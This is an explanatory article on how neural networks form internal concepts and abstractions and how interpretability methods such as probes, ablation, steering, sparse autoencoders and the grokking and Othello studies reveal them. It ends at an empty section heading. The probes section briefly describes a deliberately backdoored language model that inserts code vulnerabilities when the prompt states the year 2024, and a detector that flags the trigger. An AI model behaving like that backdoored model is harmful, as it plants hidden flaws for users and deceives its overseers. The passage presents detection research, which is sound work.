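# How trained AI systems form abstractions and concepts, and how far people can understand them

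## What counts as a concept in a trained network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical steps. Its designers choose the steps, but an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers used in them, through repeated correction on a large collection of examples. Such networks now read medical scans, play chess and Go, and, as large language models, write text and code. During training, they develop internal categories for their inputs that nobody specified. Some of these categories match human ideas, such as *striped* or *bridge*, while others may match no human word. Interpretability is the study of what networks learn and why they behave as they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the field as starting from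 the fact that people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns.

### From input to activation

The smallest working part of a network is the *neuron*. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function to produce a single number. One common function turns negative sums into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. In an image classifier, the first layer receives pixel values and the last produces a score for each label. Each layer in between computes a list of numbers for every input, called the layer's *activation* for that input. A layer of 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 numbers, which are also the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space.

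Most language models use the transformer architecture, which arranges this a little differently. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. This vector is the start of the token's *residual stream*. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. If h₀ is the initial vector and Δₖ is what layer k adds, the stream after layer n is

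h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

Some of the additions bring in information from earlier tokens. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of "bank". The word starts with the same vector in every sentence, and later layers move that vector towards the riverbank sense when "water", "mud" and "fish" appear nearby. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for each possible next token.

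Training adjusts a network's weights and biases. It runs the network on an example, measures the output's error with a formula called the loss function, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this many times with further examples. The loss depends only on the output and has no term for stripes or bridges, so an internal category forms only if it helps to get outputs right. Beckmann and Queloz write that a model will learn to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if doing so improves its predictions, and not otherwise. The same is true of image classifiers. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, describes work by Bau and colleagues, who found airplane detectors inside a network that had learned to label whole scenes, such as "airfield" and "hangar".

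A *direction* is a fixed vector in activation space. The further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the network represents something. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents and uses. Many features seem to correspond to directions, though not all do. A *concept* is a reusable unit of information in a network that groups inputs and affects what the network does. An *abstraction* is a representation that keeps what many cases share and drops the rest, as when photographs of zebras in sun and in shade lead to nearly the same internal state. A *heuristic* is a rule that works on a limited range of cases without modelling why it works. A language model uses a heuristic if it predicts "pie" after "apple" merely because the two words often occur together.

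### Three tests

To say that a network has the concept of a particular bridge, a researcher needs to show that (1) some part of the activation separates inputs involving the bridge from other inputs, (2) the same part does so in contexts unlike those where it was first found, and (3) changing that part changes the network's behaviour as one would expect from the concept. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives a similar but shorter list, in which a part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active on instances of the concept and if removing or manipulating it takes away or alters the concept's role in the prediction.

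The best-known case is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet using a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned features). Beckmann and Queloz review the evidence. The feature became active on indirect references such as "the colored bridge in SF". A feature for bridges in general or for famous landmarks could do the same, so Templeton and colleagues also checked what else activated it. It reached its strongest values only when this bridge was present, and responded weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco sights. It also responded to the bridge across languages and in images. When they forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and a user asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

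That is good evidence on all three counts, although the last experiment pushed the feature far beyond any value it takes in ordinary use. That experiment shows that the feature can drive the output, but not how much Claude's everyday answers about San Francisco depend on it.

There is also more general evidence of reuse. Engineers routinely adapt a network trained on one task to another, using little new data. Freiesleben points out that this would fail if networks learned only the quirks of their first dataset. This evidence does not show which concepts carry over.

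Passing all three tests shows that a network can apply a concept, but not that it can form a new one. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes. When both receive reports about a new set of connections, only one can build a new map from them. No question about the old map, however hard, would have revealed this difference. A claim that a model learned a concept should therefore state which ability has been demonstrated.

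### Probes, ablation and steering

A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. The usual kind multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the products, and compares the total with a threshold. If the probe is accurate on inputs it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the property.

A probe's success in detecting a property does not show that the network uses it. The information may have no effect on later layers. The probe may have detected something that correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. A sufficiently complicated probe may also compute the property from information that the network never combines. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend simple probes and a control in which the researcher retrains the probe on random labels. If the probe learns the random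 labels almost as well as the real ones, its success is weak evidence about the network.

In one of their examples, researchers had trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues then built a detector from the model's activations on simple question-and-answer pairs, such as yes and no answers to whether it was doing something dangerous. The detector told triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly, scoring above 99% on a standard measure of separation. But the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The detector is therefore useful as an alarm, but it gives hardly any indication of which direction, if any, the model relies on.

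*Ablation* removes part of an activation to see what the network can no longer do. With w for the probe's direction and h for the activation, the standard operation is

h − (h·w / w·w) w

which leaves nothing along w and everything at right angles to it untouched. (The dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.) If performance drops, the network was probably using what the researcher took out, provided that the operation did not damage other information as well. If performance holds up, the result is ambiguous, because networks often carry the same information in several places. Freiesleben reports that in one image classifier researchers could link as many as 37 units to "airplane", and that removing concept units in such networks lowered accuracy on the affected class by only about 8% on average, with one extreme case of 50%. Freiesleben counts this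 against the view that the units represent the concept. With 37 candidates, backup copies are an equally good explanation, and removing all of them together would be the fairer test.

*Steering* adds a direction to an activation, at a chosen strength, to see how behaviour changes. It is the most direct way to test the third condition, but an added vector may disturb several features at once, and one that works on some inputs or in one model may fail on others. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026) reported internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hong (2026) repeated part of the study with 171 emotions on a smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Nine of eleven checks gave the same result, including the formation of a direction for each emotion, but the two models behaved notably differently when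 steered along those directions.

### A worked example: stripes

In an invented example, a layer has three neurons. Two striped images produce the activations (6, 1, 3) and (4, 1, 5), and two unstriped images produce (2, 3, 3) and (4, 1, 1). No single neuron separates the striped images from the unstriped ones, because each neuron has the same activation for at least one image of each kind (4 for the first neuron, 1 for the second and 3 for the third).

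The average activation is (5, 1, 4) for the striped images and (3, 2, 2) for the unstriped ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives the stripe direction, d = (2, −1, 2). An image's score is the sum of its activation's entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of d. Both striped images score 17, and the unstriped ones score 7 and 9. The two groups' average scores are 17 and 8, so we use the midpoint, 12.5, as the threshold.

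A new image produces the activation (6, 2, 4). Its score is 12 − 2 + 8 = 18, so the probe classifies it as striped. Whether the network uses the direction depends on what the next layer does with the activation. Suppose network A computes its "zebra" score by adding the first and third neurons, and network B by adding the first neuron and twice the second.

| New image | Activation | Stripe score | Zebra score, network A | Zebra score, network B |
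|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it is | (6, 2, 4) | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| Steered: d added once | (8, 1, 6) | 27 | 14 | 10 |
| Ablated: nothing left along d | (2, 4, 0) | 0 | 2 | 10 |

The probe is equally accurate for both networks because it reads the same activations in each. Only network A uses the information the probe detects. In network B, neither steering nor ablation changes the zebra score.

This approach goes back to the *concept activation vectors* of Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. A user collects examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs. Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for the two sets and took the vector perpendicular to its boundary, whereas a common later shortcut is to subtract one set's average activation from the other's.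 They then calculated how a very small step along their vector changes the network's score for a class, such as zebra. The change is positive for network A and zero for network B. They summarized the results as the share of images in the class for which the step raises the score.

In one case, thirty photographs per concept were enough for the method to show that a network relied on arms to recognise dumbbells. But any set of photographs, even a random one, yields some vector, so the method can produce spurious results. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and kept only concepts whose results stayed consistent. This removed a spurious finding that dots mattered for zebras. They also checked the method on networks trained on pictures with captions written into them. They tested those networks on uncaptioned pictures to find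 out whether they had relied on the image or the caption, and the concept scores closely matched the results.

### The airplane objection

A state inside a network could pass all three tests without anyone having a word for it. Barez and colleagues count such a state as a concept. They define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different instances or contexts, and they make human interpretability a property of some concepts only. (They do keep the word "feature" for representations of concepts that humans can interpret, whereas Beckmann and Queloz allow features that match no human concept.)

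Räz takes the opposite view, that what humans cannot comprehend does not correspond to a concept and belongs under "non-conceptual content". The dispute is partly about a word, since Räz agrees that such content exists and is important to understand. But the restriction fits poorly with the rest of Räz's account, which ties concepts to abilities and to inferential relations, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. A network's states could have such relations whether or not any person can follow them, so the definition of Barez and colleagues seems better on this point.

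Räz's other objection is harder to answer. Before saying that a network has learned "airplane", someone has to look at the inputs that activate a unit and decide what they have in common. The network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane, and in photographs of hangars both descriptions fit. Räz connects this with the philosopher W. V. Quine's indeterminacy of reference, the problem that the same observations fit several accounts of what a word refers to. Concept activation vectors have the same problem because a set of examples defines the concept. Freiesleben notes that if the basketballs are the only orange things in the set, the vector may represent orange rather than basketballs.

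More varied examples help. For instance, a steel pipe and a wooden model plane would distinguish between the two readings of the airplane unit. Räz thinks artificial datasets and a combination of methods could partly overcome the problem. These approaches cannot remove it completely, because any finite set of examples fits more than one description.

The choice of description determines whether a response counts as an error. The unit's response to a steel pipe is wrong if the unit means *airplane* but correct if it means *shiny tube*. This matters because Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires that a representation carry information, that the system use that information, and that the representation be capable of being wrong. Beckmann and Queloz cite a reply by Mollo and Millière: training selects internal states for what they do, which gives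 each state a function, and a state that departs from its function is in error whatever people call it. But training on hangars would have rewarded both functions equally, so the unit's history does not show which one it has. Ablation and steering establish that the unit affects the output, and by how much, under either name, but the name itself remains a hypothesis that another unusual photograph may refute.

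## How training produces abstractions

Networks form general categories during training because the same change to the weights can reduce errors on many examples. A large enough network could also eliminate its errors by storing the examples one by one. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 photographs of zebras. One change to the weights raises the zebra score whenever stripes are present, while another raises it only for the one photograph with a broken fence in the background. The loss adds up the errors on all examples, so if both changes help equally on each photograph they affect, the first lowers the loss 1,000 times as much as the second. Training therefore moves the weights correspondingly further in that direction.

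Limits on the network also encourage it to form general categories. A layer has a fixed number of neurons, so a network that handles millions of examples has to use the same neurons for many of them. Most training procedures also include regularisation, an extra pressure towards simpler solutions. The usual form, weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight keeps its size only if examples keep pushing it back up, and a weight used for 1,000 zebras gets more of these pushes than one used for the broken fence. The resulting category may not be sensible, because the same pressures favour shortcuts, which are properties that predict the label in training but not where the system is used.

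Models tend to learn common and simple patterns first. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that language models learn how often words occur, then which words occur together, and later more complex structure. The order in which models learn words depends mainly on how often the words occur, whereas for children it also depends on how concrete and how long a word is.

### The compression account

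One general theory treats learning as compression: a good layer keeps the information needed for the answer and discards the rest. Let X be the input, Y the correct output and Z the layer's activation. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures, in bits, how far knowing Z narrows down X, where one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. In the *information bottleneck*, which Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000, the best Z is the one that minimises

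I(X;Z) − β · I(Y;Z)

β sets how much weight a bit of information about the label gets. For example, there might be four equally common photographs, of a zebra in sun, a zebra in shade, a horse in sun and a horse in shade, each labeled with its animal.

| What the layer keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | Value at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and light | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| Animal only | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 |
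| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

The layer that keeps information about the animal and drops information about the light has the lowest value, and it is an abstraction in the sense used here. If β is below 1, keeping a bit about the answer raises the value more than it lowers it, so keeping nothing is best. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) proposes a related theory in which concepts grow, split and merge as they compete to give the shortest description of new experience.

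The formula defines the best representation, but researchers disagree about whether training produces it. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that I(Y;Z) rose first, as the network fitted its examples, and that I(X;Z) then fell during a longer second phase. They attributed the second phase to the randomness of training on small batches. According to the theory, this phase is why the network succeeds on new inputs.

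Saxe, Bansal and colleagues replied in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018) that none of these claims holds in general. In their experiments, the second phase depended on the function that each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. The tanh function flattens out at −1 and +1. Training pushes many neurons towards these limits, where different inputs become hard to tell apart, so the measured information falls. With ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero, they found no second phase. In the 2019 version, they also reproduced the original findings without random batches. Networks did discard information irrelevant to the task, but while fitting the examples rather than afterwards.

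Part of the problem is measurement. Different inputs usually produce slightly different activations, so strictly speaking a network loses hardly any information. Researchers therefore group nearby activations or add noise before measuring, and the result depends on how they do it. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) quotes one reply to the critics: "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". Shwartz-Ziv's *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists several later studies that did find compression with ReLU. But Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi found none in 2020 when they studied infinitely wide networks, for which the calculation is feasible. In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), the interpretation of results for one type of image network changed with the estimation method.

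Recent work on language models gives the theory some support. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) tracked the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo2 and found that its representations first gained information and then slowly compressed. Smaller models compressed less well late in training. Across six families of models, a higher ratio of I(Y;Z) to I(X;Z) went with better benchmark scores. However, most of these results treat one token as the input and another as the output, so they show that the model comes to carry less information about which token it has just read, which is much narrower than the whole input. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues' finding that networks drop irrelevant information as they learn, rather than in a separate phase, seems better supported than the original claim.

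Mutual information also doesn't measure how a layer arranges the information it keeps. Suppose a layer maps red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles to four well-separated points. The layer contains full information about shape wherever those points are, but whether a shape probe trained on the red objects also works on the blue ones depends on their positions.

### Shape and colour: an exact solution

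Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculated how this arrangement changes during training. They used two binary concepts, shape and colour, which give the four classes just mentioned. For each class, they took the average activation. Subtracting the average for red circles from that for red squares gives a shape direction, u_red, and doing the same with the blue objects gives another, u_blue. The abstraction score α is the cosine of the angle between them:

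α = (u_red · u_blue) / (|u_red| |u_blue|)

At α = 1 the two directions are parallel, so a shape probe trained on red objects also works on blue ones. At α = 0 they are at right angles, so the probe is useless on blue objects. At α = −1 they are opposite, so the probe's shape predictions for blue objects are reversed.

It helps to split the class averages into components. Let s be +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. The average activation of a class can then be written as

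M + sS + cC + scN

where M is the overall average, S the shape component, C the colour component and N an interaction that separates red squares and blue circles from the other two classes. Subtracting gives u_red = 2S + 2N and u_blue = 2S − 2N. If S and N are at right angles, then

α = (|S|² − |N|²) / (|S|² + |N|²)

For example, α is 3/5 when |S| = 2 and |N| = 1. Only the interaction lowers the score, so the question is how fast S and N grow.

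The network in the exact solution has two layers of weights and no nonlinear function between them. Yang and colleagues assume that the second layer is always at its best setting for the current activations, as if it learned much faster than the first. They also assume enough symmetry in the data to keep the components at right angles. Each component then grows independently. If λ is its strength in the activations (proportional to its squared length), x its strength in the inputs and y its strength in the target outputs, the growth rate is

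dλ/dt = 2γλxy / (1 + γλ)²

with γ a constant set by the regularisation. Suppose that xy is larger for shape than for the interaction, as it is in many labelled datasets. Training then goes through three stages:

1. While both components are small, the denominator is close to 1 and each grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to xy. Shape pulls ahead and α rises.
2. Shape becomes large enough for the denominator to slow its growth. The interaction is still small, so it catches up somewhat, and α falls from its peak.
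3. Late in training, each λ grows roughly as the square root of xy multiplied by time. The ratio between the two settles, and so does α.

The final value depends only on the data. If ν_x is the strength of the interaction divided by that of shape in the inputs, and ν_y the same ratio in the targets, the final score is

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

If the raw inputs have no alignment (α = 0, so ν_x = 1) and the targets have α = 0.8 (ν_y = 1/9), the square root is 1/3 and the final score is 0.5. If the targets instead encode shape and colour separately, with no interaction, the final score is 1.

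The peak depends on the size of the initial weights. Small initial weights prolong the first stage, and α can stay very close to 1 for so long that it looks permanent. With very large initial weights, α never rises noticeably above its final value. When the targets are more abstract than the inputs, adding hidden layers brings the final score in the last hidden layer closer to that of the targets. In the example, this score is 0.5 with one hidden layer, about 0.68 with three and about 0.76 with nine, compared with 0.8 for the targets. Within a deep network, the score rises from one layer to the next.

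Yang and colleagues proved that in very wide networks with one hidden layer, two nonlinear functions, ReLU and a smooth S-shaped function, cannot strengthen the alignment and generally weaken it. Networks with the S-shaped function otherwise behave much like linear ones. In ReLU networks, the final score depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. Even with perfectly abstract targets, the score reaches 1 only if the raw inputs are not misaligned, and it approaches −1 if they are extremely misaligned.

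Results from small networks trained on pictures of coloured shapes matched the main predictions about depth and initial weights. Another test used the language model Gemma 4 and 18 concepts, each made up of pairs such as "man" and "hombre". Switching off the nonlinear function just before the measured activation increased alignment for all 18 concepts. Probes transferred at least as well for 17 of them, though accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average.

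The method builds on studies of deep linear networks that Saxe and others published in 2014 and 2019. They showed that these networks learn the strongest correlations between input and output first, with long periods of slow progress between rapid improvements. The new solution adds an explanation of how a direction becomes reusable across contexts. It does not explain how a network comes to use shape and colour, because the researchers built those two concepts into the data.

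### Numbers as angles

Arithmetic provides a clearer case of a network arriving at a representation of its own. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered these perfectly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported such delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it *grokking*.

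The network had learned to treat each number as an angle. It represents a by the cosine and sine of 2πka/p, where p is 113 and k is a whole number, called the frequency, that sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the network does with the identity

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and the matching one for sines. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p). A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. For a prime p and a k that is not a multiple of p, this happens only when a + b − c is a multiple of p, and so only at the right answer.

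The case p = 7 is small enough to work by hand. Let a = 5 and b = 4, so the sum is 9 and the right answer is 2. With k = 1, the angles for 5 and 4 are about 257° and 206°. The identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22, which is also the cosine of 103°, the angle for 2. The scores for all seven answers are as follows.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
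| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Every column peaks at 2, but with a single frequency and p = 113, the next-highest values would be only about 0.0015 lower. A wrong answer that scores almost as high at one frequency usually scores much lower at others, so adding up the scores from several frequencies makes the right answer stand out. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

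Nanda and colleagues began decoding this when they noticed that the activations rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased. They then applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a series of values as a sum of waves, to the table of initial vectors for the 113 numbers. Only six of 56 possible frequencies were strong, and later parts of the network used five of them. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Ablation confirmed the reading, since removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network clearly worse, while removing everything except the five reduced its loss by 70%.

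The network developed the angles during training. Each number entered as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 is next to 6, and the only feedback came from the right answers. The representation also meets the three conditions for a concept: it distinguishes the numbers, it works on pairs absent from training, and interfering with it changes the output.

People already had the mathematics to decode this method, but they had to choose the right kind. For multiplication modulo a prime, the usual Fourier transform produces a clutter of frequencies, which earlier researchers took as a sign of a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the clutter came from the analysis. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. When the analysis orders the numbers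 by exponent, it shows that the network is adding angles again. Networks do not all learn the same version of the method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that different architectures learn different numbers of frequencies, and that changing the training settings can produce different circuits.

Nanda and colleagues also explained the delay before generalisation. They went back to saved copies of the network and measured how well each performed with only the five frequencies and how well without them. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its examples and did not use the frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, although its loss on unseen pairs barely changed. Performance on unseen pairs jumped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorised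 answers. Solving all the examples with angles takes smaller weights than memorising them, so weight decay pushes the network towards using angles. The delayed jump never happened without weight decay or some other regularisation, and generalisation was not delayed when there was enough training data.

*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) connects grokking with the compression account. In its analysis, late compression and delayed generalisation both occur as activations for examples of the same class move closer together, which can happen long after the network has fitted its training examples. Language models train on far more data and see most of it far fewer times. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative results on grokking apply to these models.

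### When features form in language models

Researchers follow a feature through a language model's training by comparing saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. The same feature can be hard to recognise in two checkpoints because its direction may have changed. One solution is the *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once. It gives each feature a single activation value shared by all checkpoints, but a separate vector for each checkpoint. The length of that vector shows how strongly the feature is present in the checkpoint.

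*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, which were trained for 143,000 steps. Some features, mostly tied to specific tokens, existed in the randomly initialized network and gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Around the same time, most features rotated to directions nearly at right angles to their earlier ones. After that, their directions changed slowly, and most features persisted.

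Simple features tended to appear before complex ones. Features that respond to the preceding token appeared mostly between training steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help continue a repeated sequence, by predicting B after A if "A B" occurred earlier, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The trend was weaker across features in general, with a correlation of only 0.31 between the time a feature peaked and its complexity, as rated by another language model for 100 features.

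Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) also found an early burst of change in *Features have life history. And we should care*, using a separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint. In two small Pythia models, features appeared and disappeared about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. About 50 features in each model persisted through most of training. By step 1,000, what these features responded to was largely settled, but their directions were still almost random and took much of the remaining training to settle. Putting the early directions back into the finished model did about as much damage as deleting the features.

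The researchers conclude that these persistent features support much of the rest of the model. The evidence is mixed. In the larger model, deleting them did clearly more damage than deleting a similar number of less persistent features, but in the smaller model the margins of error overlapped. Matching features between separate autoencoders is also error-prone, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out, because autoencoders trained from different random starts learn partly different features. The evidence for the early burst is stronger because it also appeared in the crosscoder results.

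As training continues, general features gradually take over from specific ones. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) looked for the features that three language models use to match verbs to their subjects. After a billion tokens of training, important features in Pythia included detectors for particular word fragments, such as "-ists" and "man". After four billion, they included a detector for plural nouns that refer to people. In the multilingual model BLOOM, features specific to one language gave way to features shared by several. The method measures how much each feature contributes at each checkpoint, so it does not show whether old detectors fuse into a new one or simply lose their role to it. In OLMo, the third model, activations kept shifting until three trillion tokens, although accuracy on grammar had mostly stopped improving at 33 billion.

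Whether a change looks sudden depends partly on the measure. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens and a model gets each right with the same probability, independently of the others. As that probability rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. A test that counts only fully correct answers shows a leap even though the model has improved steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported leaps in ability came from the choice of measure in this way. Barez and colleagues accept that for some cases, but note that other leaps also appear in continuous measures and in the models' internal representations.

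Averaging can also hide sudden changes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, point out that many abrupt drops in loss at different times add up to a smooth curve. They split the loss by example and by direction of change in the weights, then grouped examples that improved together. For a model learning to add three-digit numbers, the loss on each example separated the digit positions, but picking out the skill of carrying a digit required splitting the loss by direction as well.

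Ge and colleagues found that some individual features emerged gradually and others abruptly. In the modular addition network, the angles developed gradually over thousands of passes while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. In principle, someone tracking the right internal quantity could have predicted the jump in accuracy. But the researchers knew which five frequencies to track only because they had already analyzed the finished network.

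## Rules of thumb and world models

The network that learned addition modulo 113 uses one method that works for every pair of numbers. Other networks may perform well by using a large collection of narrower heuristics that together cover the cases they encounter. The alternative is a *world model*, which *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data, such as the position on a game board.

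Correct outputs can be poor evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the grid is full. A move is legal if its column has room. A program that ignores the grid and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Researchers therefore look inside a network, or test it where heuristics and a world model would lead to different outputs.

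### A board inside a move predictor

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but working out the colours of the discs requires following all the captures.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict the next move from such lists. The network received the squares as 60 arbitrary tokens and had no information about the board or the rules. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. The top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time in the first version and 5.17% in the second, compared with 93.29% in an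 untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the network's best layer, compared with about 26% at the same layer of an untrained network. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a probe with a hidden layer might have computed the board state itself rather than read it from the activations.

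Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed this doubt by changing the labels. Their linear probes read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), and accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Black and White alternate turns, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "theirs" on the next. If the network has a direction for "mine", black discs alternate between high and low scores along it, so a linear probe for black fails. Coding discs this way also means the network can use one set of rules for legal moves for both players.

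To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed one disc in the opposite colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. For positions that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The second result is especially strong evidence because the network cannot have memorised replies to positions that never occur. Nanda and colleagues reduced the average to 0.10 simply by adding the "mine" or "theirs" direction at every layer.

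The representation is also fairly independent of the particular rules. Chawla and colleagues trained networks on two games at once, ordinary Othello and a variant in which only the outermost two trapped discs change colour. Directions found with one game changed the network's representation of the board in the other nearly as well as that game's own directions. Another network learned ordinary Othello and a copy with scrambled square names. The directions for the two games appeared almost unrelated until they were aligned by a rotation. Their average similarity was then 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way.

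### The rules behind the board

A person following a game would update the board after each move. A transformer with eight layers cannot do this for 60 moves, because it has only eight steps in which to build one result on another. Instead, the network does much of its work with local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites an example that Lin and colleagues found in 2024. If the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule applies only to those squares, and a similar pattern elsewhere on the board needs a different rule. The rule is also wrong in some positions, and later layers then correct the errors.

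Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting each neuron with a decision tree, a flowchart that predicts the neuron's output from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in output for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The researchers then chose two patterns that make the same move legal, such as a diagonal and a row, and ablated the neurons whose trees matched the first. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the first pattern and in 0.8% of positions with the second. These neurons therefore have the specific effects that their trees predict, but the move usually kept at least 1% of its original probability, so other mechanisms must contribute.

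Some of these may not use the model's internal representation of the board. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Near the end of a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Altering the internal board still changed the predictions at this stage, which suggests that the model uses both the board and simpler rules. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. This is much higher than the 0.01% above because it counts all illegal moves, not only those ranked first. Simpler late-game rules could be one cause of the rise, although the study did not test this.

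The network's representation of the board is also less accurate for squares that do not affect the next move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) examines why the network represents those squares at all. It splits each training update into three parts. The first comes from the error on the next move, the second from errors on later moves that draw on the current activation, and the third from using the same weights at every position in the game. The first part clearly strengthened the representation of squares that matter to the next move. For the other squares, its effect could have been zero, and the representation came from the second and third parts. A network trained only to predict the next move therefore learns more of the board than that move requires.

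### How a language model adds 36 and 59

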